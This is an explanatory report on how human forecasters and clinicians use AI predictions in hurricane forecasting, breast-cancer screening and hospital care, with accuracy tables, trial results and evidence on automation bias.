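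The Center began using AI models in its operations in late June, its operations chief, Dan Brown, told AFP in The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026). In September 2025, Wallace Hogsett, the Center's science and operations officer, described the models as additional tools at an early stage in WLRN's *‘Big leap forward’* (2025). A month later, specialists were blending DeepMind's track with HCCA's in the official forecast for Melissa.

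The final results for the season appeared in March 2026. The first table gives the average track error in nautical miles (1 nautical mile is 1.85 km). All rows for a given basin cover the same set of forecasts.

| Basin | Forecast | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | DeepMind | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
| | Official | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
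| | Consensus (HCCA) | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| | US global model (GFS) | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| Eastern Pacific | DeepMind | 27.5 | 38.7 | 45.3 | 56.7 | 87.3 |
| | Official | 27.3 | 41.1 | 52.6 | 77.8 | 111.9 |
| | Consensus (HCCA) | 26.3 | 43.2 | 57.3 | 81.5 | 121.3 |
| | US global model (GFS) | 30.0 | 54.5 | 78.2 | 119.0 | 159.1 |

The second gives the average intensity error in knots. The consensus aid in the Atlantic rows is FSSE, which did better than HCCA there at most ranges.

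| Basin | Forecast | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic | DeepMind | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| | Official | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| | Consensus (FSSE) | 9.0 | 14.2 | 16.5 | 18.3 | 21.6 |
| | US global model (GFS) | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| Eastern Pacific | DeepMind | 8.6 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 15.9 | 16.7 |
| | Official | 7.9 | 10.3 | 10.5 | 14.5 | 14.2 |
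| | Consensus (HCCA) | 7.2 | 10.6 | 11.3 | 14.6 | 14.1 |
| | US global model (GFS) | 11.4 | 15.3 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 18.5 |

The DeepMind model's track errors in the Atlantic were 15 to 18% smaller than those of the specialists' official forecasts from one to three days ahead, and its track errors in the eastern Pacific were 27% smaller at four days. The official intensity forecasts were better than the model's at every range in the eastern Pacific and about equal to them in the Atlantic. In the final figures, the model beat the official Atlantic intensity forecast at only three of the eight ranges, from 36 to 60 hours, although Local 10 credits it with doing so at most ranges.

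These averages cover few storms. The Atlantic comparison at five days uses 59 forecasts, and consecutive forecasts of one storm tend to share the same mistake, so the official forecast's small lead at that range is weak evidence that it was more accurate. Specialists also saw the DeepMind output before they wrote the official forecast, so some of its accuracy comes from DeepMind's model.

A model's track record does not automatically apply to its next version. In September 2025, in the middle of the season, Google changed the part of its system that identifies storms, and it has since released newer versions of the model. Lowry told NPR, in KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that AI models can receive updates every few months or even weeks, while traditional models get one a year at best. Fast updates help accuracy but leave less time to test each version on real storms.

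In 2026 the National Hurricane Center added the DeepMind model to some of its consensus aids for track and intensity. This creates a small risk that specialists will count the model's forecast twice. In July, for example, a Center discussion described a track that blended a simple consensus aid with the DeepMind track, which would count DeepMind twice if the aid already included it.

A paper on the model, published in *Nature* in August 2026, evaluated more than 200 tropical cyclones around the world. It found that the model gained about one day on earlier operational models, with its three-day forecasts about as accurate as their two-day forecasts. Its authors included DeepMind researchers and forecasters from the Center, according to Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026).

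Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports Franklin's figures for 2026 up to 6 September, which don't come from the developers. DeepMind's model predicted track more accurately than all other publicly available guidance across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, with errors up to 30% smaller than the official forecast's at five days. On intensity it only matched the official forecast, and HCCA did better than both.

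### Melissa: when to forecast a Category 5

On the morning of 25 October 2025, Melissa was a slow tropical storm south-east of Jamaica with winds of 60 knots. Roughly 40 of the 50 runs in DeepMind's ensemble showed it becoming a Category 5 hurricane, about as many as in the previous forecast cycles. Philippe Papin, the specialist on duty, forecast a peak of 135 knots, just under the Category 5 threshold. He explained in the National Hurricane Center's *Tropical Storm Melissa Discussion Number 17* (2025) that he was "not ready to forecast that intensity yet given the track uncertainty".

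Melissa's track would affect its intensity because the water south of Jamaica was exceptionally warm and the island's mountains would weaken the storm once it came ashore. The learned models forecast that Melissa would keep moving west or slightly south of west over that water, while the physics-based models forecast that it would drift towards the island sooner.

Six hours later Papin raised the forecast peak to 140 knots, which is Category 5. Melissa was by then a Category 1 hurricane with winds of 80 knots. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Melissa Discussion Number 18* (2025) lists what had changed. An eye was forming on satellite and radar images, and a microwave image showed a ring that often precedes rapid strengthening. The models' predicted tracks had moved closer together, and even the GFS, which had been predicting a track too far east, now predicted that the storm would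 reach Jamaica. A physics-based hurricane model also predicted a Category 5 peak.

The share of DeepMind members at Category 5 was still about four-fifths. The discussions suggest that the ensemble had shown a Category 5 as a possibility for several cycles, and that Papin adopted it once observations and other models supported it. KSL describes the forecast as the result of relying largely on DeepMind, which is a stronger claim than the discussions support. In a later discussion, the National Hurricane Center counted 48 of the 50 members at Category 5.

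Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 with winds of 160 knots, which tied the Atlantic record for strength at landfall. Reinhart's *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges* gives a preliminary death toll of 45 in Jamaica and 93 across the Caribbean. The National Hurricane Center had given almost three days' notice of a Category 5 landfall. According to *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025), it had never before predicted a Category 5 for a hurricane that was still so weak. The predicted peak was nevertheless 20 knots too low.

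Over the whole storm, the DeepMind model's track forecast was as good as the official one or slightly better. The official intensity forecast had smaller errors than every model up to four days ahead. One storm is little evidence for either comparison, and Hogsett put more weight on results over a full season (Freedman, 2025, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*).

Papin wrote that Category 4 and Category 5 landfalls in Jamaica would differ very little in their overall effects. In both of his discussions, he told Jamaicans to finish their preparations that day. By the cost-loss rule, the morning forecast was already far above any sensible threshold for protecting people, so his six-hour wait for better evidence probably did little harm. It would have done much more harm if a lower official forecast had led people to stay in dangerous places.

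### Isaias: choosing between two groups of models

The Center faced a harder choice with Isaias. Its first advisory, on Tuesday 6 October 2026, forecast a Category 2 hurricane even though the storm did not yet have a name. The forecast agreed with DeepMind's model, while many physics-based models predicted a weaker storm on a different track.

The two groups also disagreed about where Isaias would come ashore. Three days before landfall, the GFS and the European physics-based model predicted it would hit around Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's model predicted the Florida Panhandle, hundreds of kilometres further east. On Wednesday the Center moved its track east but kept it west of both the DeepMind and HCCA tracks, according to EconoTimes' *NHC Shifts Isaias Forecast East as AI Models Point Farther East* (2026). This was a hedge, because a track between two predictions limits the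 error whichever one is right.

Early on Thursday the two groups of models still differed on the storm's track. The National Hurricane Center's *Hurricane Isaias Discussion Number 7* (2026) explains that Isaias should turn north because high pressure was building near the Bahamas and a trough, an elongated area of low pressure, was sharpening over Texas. Both groups predicted the turn, so the forecaster cited past performance to choose between their tracks, noting that DeepMind and HCCA had been the best track guidance of the year. Brennan gave CNN a second reason, that the AI models had changed less from one run to the next.

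The specialist forecasting Melissa had waited for physical evidence that supported the model, whereas the main argument for Isaias's eastern track was that DeepMind had been right more often. That argument is legitimate, and the 2025 and 2026 figures support it, but it is weaker than it looks for any single storm because forecasters cannot tell much from an average about whether that storm is an exception. Brennan acknowledged that the model did poorly on the track of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific.

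Isaias made landfall near Destin, Florida, on the evening of 9 October as a Category 2 hurricane with winds of 105 mph. At least four people died, and more than 670,000 customers lost power. Google says its model's landfall predictions were within 60 km of the true location from three days out. Infobae reports that the weather company HurriLab found the physics-based models predicted landfall more than a day later than it occurred, with track errors more than twice the recent five-year average. The official intensity forecast was 20 to 40% more accurate than DeepMind's, according to Brennan's figures.

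If the Center had followed the physics-based models, it would have directed its most urgent warnings too far west, and people in the Panhandle would have had less time to prepare for a stronger storm. But the decision also shows how much the Center now depends on one company's model, and no specialist could have worked out from DeepMind's output why the track should lie further east.

### What the forecaster adds

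Specialists are most clearly useful at short range, where it helps to see what the storm is doing now. In 2025, the official 12-hour intensity forecasts had an error of 6.1 knots in the Atlantic, compared with 7.1 for DeepMind, and 5.4 knots in the eastern Pacific, compared with 6.3 for DeepMind. Brown told AFP that an algorithm doesn't examine live aircraft and satellite data to work out a storm's current structure.

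Cangialosi and colleagues report that the official forecasts also beat all the models, including DeepMind, at predicting rapid intensification in 2025. Rapid intensification is a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots in a day. The comparison uses the Center's score, which divides the number of correct warnings by the total number of correct warnings, missed events and false alarms. DeepMind's ensemble gave the best probabilities of rapid intensification two to three days ahead but did poorly at short range.

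Forecasters also argue that they make the forecast steadier. If the predicted track swings towards a town and away again every six hours, officials could order an evacuation, cancel it and then order it again. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest average track error, but its predictions kept shifting. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner and with steadier timing. Lowry, writing for Local 10, says the Center knowingly gives up some accuracy for this consistency.

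The policy of keeping successive forecasts consistent has a drawback that its defenders mention less often. If users can tell that the next forecast will probably move further in the same direction, the current one leaves out something the forecaster already believes. The Center used to raise its intensity forecasts a step at a time as a storm strengthened, so they often lagged behind the storm. It broke with that habit in its early forecasts for Melissa and Isaias. Consistency helps when it filters out noise but does harm when it delays a warranted change, and a specialist can't always tell which is happening.

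The case for human forecasters is weakest on track. In 2025, specialists could see DeepMind's forecasts and every other model's, but their average errors at most ranges were larger than if they had copied DeepMind, though they didn't yet know how good it was. They beat HCCA, an automatic blend of models, on Atlantic track at every range except five days, but HCCA didn't yet include DeepMind. The 2026 results should provide a better test, since some of the automatic blends now do. If these blends do as well as the specialists, the argument for a person at this stage will depend on keeping forecasts steady, checking them against fresh observations and explaining the danger to the public.

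Forecasters are uneasy about relying on a model whose reasoning they can't check. "We like to know why you're getting the right answer," Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami, told NPR. Franklin called AI models harder to use than the European model or the GFS because they rely on patterns in past data and aren't constrained by physics. When a physics-based model turns a storm north, a forecaster can look in its output for the trough responsible and check whether satellites show it. If the trough isn't there, the forecaster has a reason to discount that run.

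Brennan said his forecasters are comfortable with DeepMind's model partly because they know what data it was trained on. Those data help explain why it does better than AIFS on intensity, but not why it predicts a particular track. The Center relies on the model's record, the spread of its ensemble and independent observations, which can show how far to trust the model on familiar kinds of storm.

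### Storms stronger than any on record

A learned model might fail on a storm stronger than any in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues tested this with FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model, in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (2025). They trained one version on the full ERA5 record from 1979 to 2015 and another on the same record without storms of Category 3 or above. They then ran both versions on real Category 5 storms from later years.

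The two versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well. The version trained without strong hurricanes could not accurately forecast a Category 5, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. NASA engineers faced the same danger when they applied the Crater equation to a piece of foam hundreds of times too large for it. The model's good score on everyday weather adds to the danger, because a routine accuracy check would not have revealed the problem.

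The model did better when the researchers removed strong storms from the training data for only one ocean basin. It kept some skill at forecasting Category 5 storms there, apparently by applying what it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. A learned model may therefore have less trouble forecasting an island's first Category 5 hurricane than a storm stronger than any on record worldwide.

The results may not fully apply to DeepMind's model, which uses recorded peak winds as well as ERA5. The researchers expected similar models to share the weakness because they learn in similar ways. Hurricane Melissa doesn't settle the question, because it tied the Atlantic landfall record without exceeding it and the historical archives already contain other Category 5 storms.

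Physics-based models have an advantage in principle with stronger storms, since the equations of motion still apply. But they also contain approximations that developers tuned to past weather, and the coarser global models predict intensity poorly even for ordinary hurricanes. A specialist with aircraft data would soon notice that a storm had become stronger than a learned model predicted, but by then officials might have lost the two or three days they needed for an evacuation.

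## Breast-cancer screening: an AI score that decides how many people read the image

At the National Hurricane Center, a specialist writes every official forecast, however good the models are. Breast-screening programmes have too few radiologists to give every image that much attention, and nearly all the women they screen are healthy. In some European programmes, a machine-learning system now gives each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) a risk score. The score determines how many radiologists read the image or what help those radiologists get.

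### Two readers for every image

European guidelines recommend double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. In Germany they read it independently. If either finds the image suspicious, the two discuss it with a head radiologist at a consensus conference, and if the suspicion remains, they recall the woman for more tests (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). In Skåne, in southern Sweden, the second reader can see the first reader's assessment, so the readings are less independent. In both countries the radiologists are both analysts and decision makers, because they judge the image and decide whether to recall the woman.

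The second reading finds few extra cancers for the work it takes. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. For 10,000 women, finding about four more cancers takes 10,000 extra readings, or 200 hours of work at 50 images an hour. Even two readers miss some cancers. In 20 to 30% of interval cancers, which are cancers that appear between two screenings, the earlier mammogram turns out to show highly suspicious signs.

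### A deferral rule with two thresholds

Let s(x) be the software's score for image x, and choose two thresholds, a and b, with a < b. A full deferral rule works like this:

- if s(x) < a, the software reports the image as normal and nobody reads it;
- if a ≤ s(x) ≤ b, radiologists read the image and decide;
- if s(x) > b, the software reports the image as suspicious.

In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed that software handle the images it can classify with high certainty and refer the rest to radiologists. They tested this rule on past mammograms. Two large studies, MASAI in Sweden and PRAIM in Germany, also used thresholds on an AI score, but radiologists still read every image.

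| | Low score | Middle | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full deferral | Software reports normal | Radiologists decide | Software reports suspicious |
| MASAI | One reader | One reader, with suspicious spots marked | Two readers, with suspicious spots marked |
| PRAIM | Two readers, who may see a "normal" tag | Two readers, no help | An alert if a reader calls the image normal |

Other programmes have tried the software as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the ScreenTrustCAD study, in which images that scored above a set threshold went to the consensus conference even if neither radiologist had flagged them.

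An algorithm can help even if it is worse than a radiologist at telling which images show cancer. In an example from *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026), the chance that an image with cancer scored higher than an image without it was 0.789 for the algorithm and 0.847 for the radiologists. Letting the algorithm rule out the lowest-scoring images could still find more cancers at the same false-alarm rate, though only for some false-alarm rates. The gain depends on how often the algorithm and the radiologists make the same mistakes.

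### What the rule does to 10,000 images

MASAI used Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical that scores each examination from 1 to 10. The company set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score, so the score isn't a probability of cancer. Radiologists found cancer in 7.2% of the women with a score of 10, 0.7% of those with a 9 and 0.02% of those with a 7 or less. The rate was about ten times as high at 10 as at 9, a difference that can't be inferred from the scores alone.

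Lång and colleagues report the scores for the first 39,996 women in the trial's AI group. The table scales their figures to 10,000 images. The last column shows a stricter deferral rule, which MASAI did not use, where the software alone clears images scoring 1 to 7 and two radiologists read the rest.

| Score | Images | Cancers found | Readings: double reading | Readings: MASAI | Readings: software clears 1–7 |
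|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 7,617 | 1.5 | 15,234 | 7,617 | 0 |
| 8–9 | 1,588 | 7.5 | 3,176 | 1,588 | 3,176 |
| 10 | 719 | 52 | 1,438 | 1,438 | 1,438 |
| None (software failed) | 76 | 0 | 152 | 152 | 152 |
| Total | 10,000 | 61 | 20,000 | 10,795 | 4,766 |

The MASAI rule saves 9,205 readings, or 46%. The trial reported 44% because it also counted consensus meetings. Nine of the 61 cancers had scores below 10, so finding them depended on one radiologist.

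The rule could miss cancers that only a second reader would have found, which number about 4.4 per 10,000 according to the meta-analysis. If these have the same scores as the cancers in the table, 15% would score below 10, and the rule would miss about 0.6 per 10,000. But cancers that one reader misses are probably harder for the software to detect too. In earlier studies of the same software version, 55% of interval cancers had scored below 10, and at that rate the rule would miss about 2.4 per 10,000. The scores and marks may also help radiologists find cancers that two unaided readers would miss, which would count against this loss.

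The stricter rule saves 15,234 readings but would miss the 1.5 cancers that radiologists found at scores of 1 to 7. Lång and colleagues calculate that radiologists had to read about 5,000 of these images to find one cancer, compared with 212 at scores of 8 and 9. We can apply p > C/L here too. If finding a cancer is worth L readings, a radiologist should read an image when the chance of finding one is above 1/L. If L is 1,000, the software should clear scores of 1 to 7 but not 8 or 9, while if L is 10,000, or 200 hours of a radiologist's time, a radiologist should read every image.

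Reading the images also leads to recalls that find no cancer. Radiologists recalled 259 women with scores of 1 to 7, some because they had reported a symptom such as a lump, and found six cancers among them.

The upper threshold is harder to automate. The software flagged 490 of the 39,996 examinations as extra-high risk, and radiologists were instructed to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Automatic recall would have also recalled the other 301 women, and if none of them had cancer, the group's false alarms would have risen by about half, from 617 to 918.

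### The Swedish trial

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites in south-west Sweden to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. The sixteen radiologists rolled a die before each session to choose which group's images to read. The table combines figures from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), and interval-cancer counts from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

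| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women not recalled) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

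Screening found 29% more cancers in the AI-supported group (95% interval 9% to 51%), with almost the same number of false positives. The method also cut the number of readings nearly in half.

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, because a screening method that misses dangerous cancers should leave more of them to appear later. The researchers decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if its rate was at most 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower, with a 95% interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit falls just within the 20% margin, but the result doesn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Lund University's announcement of "fewer missed cancer cases" therefore claims more than the data support. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, notes that the 12% reduction was not significant but still takes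 the trial as confirming that AI has a place in screening.

Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group, but that group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the double-reading group. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest is probably a mixture of cancers that were still undiagnosed in the double-reading group and cancers that would never have harmed anyone. Early detection may save lives in the first case but leads to needless treatment in the second.

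The sensitivity figures can't separate the two, because they count every cancer found at screening as a success. Hernström and colleagues saw no increase in the least aggressive in situ cancers (in situ cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue), and most of the extra invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. Early detection therefore probably explains much of the gap, but later screening rounds are needed to show how much.

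The trial used one make of mammography machine, one version of the software, and radiologists from one hospital, most of whom were experienced. The radiologists also knew which group each image belonged to.

### The German study

PRAIM was much larger and closer to everyday practice. It covered 461,818 women, 119 radiologists, twelve sites and machines from five manufacturers between July 2021 and February 2023. The software came from the German company Vara, where some of the study's authors work. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist called an image normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

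Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, so women were not assigned to groups at random. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers used the viewer. The radiologists could often see the "normal" tag before choosing. Some read the tagged images in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it had better tools for difficult images. The images read without AI therefore included more cancers.

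Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving most weight to images that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI, given who the readers were and whether the software had tagged the image. After the correction, readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6%. The recall rate was slightly lower with AI. Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, an increase of about 8%, so more than half of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment.

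The correction goes in the right direction, since the known bias worked against AI. To check for other biases, the researchers ran a placebo analysis, in which the true effect should have been zero. They estimated an effect of 0.8%, with an interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They concluded that no bias remained, but the interval is too wide to rule out a bias of several per cent. PRAIM shows that many different sites can use such a system without a rise in recalls. MASAI is better evidence of how many extra cancers the system finds, because women were randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. PRAIM had no results on interval cancers when it was published.

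The alerts give more direct evidence. Radiologists saw 2,233 of them, changed their assessment in 1,077 cases and eventually diagnosed 204 cancers. Eisemann and colleagues say these cancers would otherwise have been missed. Many probably would have been, but the other radiologist could have spotted some of them, and a conference is called if even one reader finds the image suspicious. Nobody yet knows how many of the rejected alerts were also correct.

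The researchers simulated a full deferral rule, under which no one reads images tagged "normal". Cancer detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls were 15% lower. The rule would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found among the 154,891 images tagged "normal" in the AI group.

### Can the reader catch the software's mistakes?

Both studies rely on radiologists to notice when the software is wrong. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues tested whether readers do. They showed them mammograms with a suggested BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious an image looks, and deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong. According to the review *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, readers were correct about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy was 19.8% for inexperienced readers,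 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

Part of the gap presumably exists because correct suggestions made some readers more accurate. But even very experienced readers were wrong more often than right after an incorrect suggestion.

This matters because a second check is worth most when it fails independently of the first. The chance that both fail on an image with cancer is

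P(both miss) = P(software misses) × P(reader misses | software misses).

Suppose the software misses 10% of cancers and a radiologist working alone misses 20%. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same 2% of cancers. If a wrong "normal" from the software raises the radiologist's miss rate on those cancers to 55%, both miss the same 5.5%.

Later experiments found similar effects with other kinds of images. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in the brain's arteries, and the software sometimes marked one that wasn't there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans unremarkable without AI and 23% with it. The share fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among very experienced ones. The groups were tiny, so the last result is weak evidence that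 experience protects people completely. The same review describes an experiment in which clinicians reading chest X-rays, including experts, followed wrong advice even after being told that the system was unreliable.

AI can also make readers more confident without making them look at the image again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists explained why they had revised their assessments of mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

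The MASAI radiologists deferred to the software much less, dismissing 61% of the extra-high-risk flags. But a false alarm is easier to check than a false reassurance, because a mark on the image shows the radiologist where to look, while a low score gives no clue to where a hidden cancer is. The trial's designers hoped the scores would make readers more alert to high-risk images and less likely to raise false alarms on low-risk ones. Lång and colleagues warn that readers could come to rely too much on the software.

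PRAIM's alert appears only after the radiologist has made a judgment, so it can't influence that judgment, but the "normal" tag is visible beforehand. Radiologists in the AI group spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged images, compared with 30 on images with neither a tag nor an alert. They found 0.13 cancers per 1,000 tagged images, while the control group found 0.23 (25 cancers in 107,164 images). We would expect a lower rate if the tag made readers less watchful. But the AI group also recalled slightly more women with tagged images, which is evidence against that explanation. With so few cancers and self-selected groups, the difference in detection may not reflect any effect of the tag.

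### Do doctors lose the skill they need to check?

Even a reader who resists wrong AI advice today may become worse at reading images without AI. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and software can highlight possible growths. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared examinations that Polish doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the share of these examinations in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

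If the fall reflects lost skill, the loss is large. But the study was observational, and it compared different patients examined without AI before and after AI was introduced. If clinics began using AI mainly for patients more likely to have growths, the rate among the others would fall even if the doctors were just as skilled. A heavier workload could have the same effect. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* also advises caution about the finding.

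Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found the opposite for beginners. Trainees who had learned with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those trained conventionally. This evidence is even weaker, because the study used past records and included only six endoscopists. Both results could be right, since a tool that shows a beginner what to look for might also lead an expert to look less carefully.

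MASAI can't show whether using AI weakens radiologists' ability to read mammograms without it. Its radiologists spent about half of their sessions reading the control group's images without AI, so they kept practising. A programme that used AI for every image would not give radiologists that practice.

### Who signs, and who chose the thresholds

In both studies, radiologists made every decision to recall a woman or clear her. Lång and colleagues consider this a practical way to meet existing medical and legal requirements, because the status of software that reads images alone is still uncertain. But in MASAI the software chose whether one or two radiologists would read a woman's images, and no person approved that choice. For 92% of women, one radiologist made a judgment that two would previously have shared.

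ScreenPoint designed the 1-to-10 scale, and the Swedish protocol required a second reader only at a score of 10. The researchers looked at the scores in their own population and set the extra-high-risk cut-off at 9.8 to flag about 1% of examinations. The thresholds for Vara's software came from past German screening data, at levels that tagged about 60% of examinations as normal and triggered an alert for 1.5%. Defining a threshold by the share of images it selects makes the workload easy to plan, but it still implies a judgment about how many readings are justified to find one cancer. The radiologist who signs the result may not have made that judgment.

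The same threshold can also select different images after a software update. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian images. The version MASAI used gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer one gave it to 93.5%. This update would send more cancers to two readers, but a programme has to check the effect of each update. Thresholds may need recalibrating at new clinics too. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that this happened when researchers ran Google's mammography system live at twelve British sites without letting it affect care, because the images or scores differed too much from the earlier data.

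Countries have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. Lund University says many Swedish regions have already started using AI-supported screening. Britain is running its own trial first, and in November 2026 the health service began recruiting nearly 700,000 women at 30 planned sites. The trial will test whether most images need only one specialist instead of two (NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*), but a specialist will still see every image.

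The British trial may also provide evidence about automation bias. In one group the AI rates images before the specialists see them, and in another it checks the images afterwards, according to the Hong Kong site unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026). Comparing the two groups could show whether specialists miss more cancers when they see a low rating first. The trial will run for about three years.

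## Experiments on what people do with a machine's stated confidence

The British screening trial will need about three years to show whether a low AI rating makes specialists miss cancers. Experiments can answer such questions sooner because the researchers choose when the machine is wrong. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University ran such an experiment with a tool that predicts which hospital patients are about to need emergency care.

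### A misleading number beside a patient's chart

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students, mostly undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. The researchers varied what the machine added: nothing, a percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations on the relevant data, or both the percentage and the annotations.

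*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants did 53 to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, but 96 to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Good performance meant high concern for patients who turned out to be emergencies and low concern for the rest.

These percentages compare the change in participants' concern with how well they told emergencies from other patients without AI, so they are not error rates. For example, if nurses without AI rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 3 for other patients, the gap is 4 points. If they do 100% worse on an emergency, their concern drops by all 4 points to 3, the same as for other patients. At 120%, it drops by 4.8 points to 2.2, so they are less concerned about the emergency than about other patients.

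An average can hide these losses. If a tool misled nurses in one case out of five and was right in the others, and each effect fell in the middle of its range (a gain of 60% and a loss of 108%), performance would still rise by about 26% on average. A hospital that looked only at the average would buy the tool, although nurses would do far worse on a fifth of their patients.

Better calibration can't prevent all misleading predictions. If a calibrated tool gives 1,000 patients a 10% chance of an emergency, about 100 of them will have one, and the low number will be misleading for each of those patients. The nurse's job is to identify them from other signs, and the experiment suggests that seeing the number makes this harder. Participants working without AI easily judged some cases that were difficult for the algorithm, but they got the same cases wrong when shown a misleading prediction.

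The annotations didn't protect them. Annotations alone had an effect similar to that of the predictions, but weaker, and adding them to a prediction changed little. The prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said "swept everything else away". The annotations might have had more influence beside a less prominent display, but the researchers did not test one.

Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) sets out two minimum requirements that Morey, Rayo and Woods draw from the results. Developers should test people and machine together, and they should include cases where the machine does badly as well as cases where it does well. The researchers also warn against just patching each failure that a test reveals, since no test finds them all. They would rather help professionals recognise and recover from failures that nobody predicted. They admit that joint tests are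 slow, expensive and hard to design. They developed the method and are building software for it, so they have an interest in it, but the recommendation follows from their data, because testing the algorithm alone could not have revealed that nurses would lose their advantage on the cases that were difficult for it.

The study does not show how often real tools mislead nurses, because the researchers chose the cases. It also included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show whether experience protects people from being misled. In Dratsch's mammogram experiment, experience helped, but experienced participants were still misled.

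### Does the combination beat the better of the two?

Nurses with a good prediction did better than nurses alone, but a hospital might also want to know whether they did better than the algorithm alone. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) gathered 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments gave 370 comparisons, which the researchers combined using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples.

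| Combination compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of people or AI | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, where people were better | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The better of the two, where AI was better | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The better of the two, in decision tasks | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, in creative tasks | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

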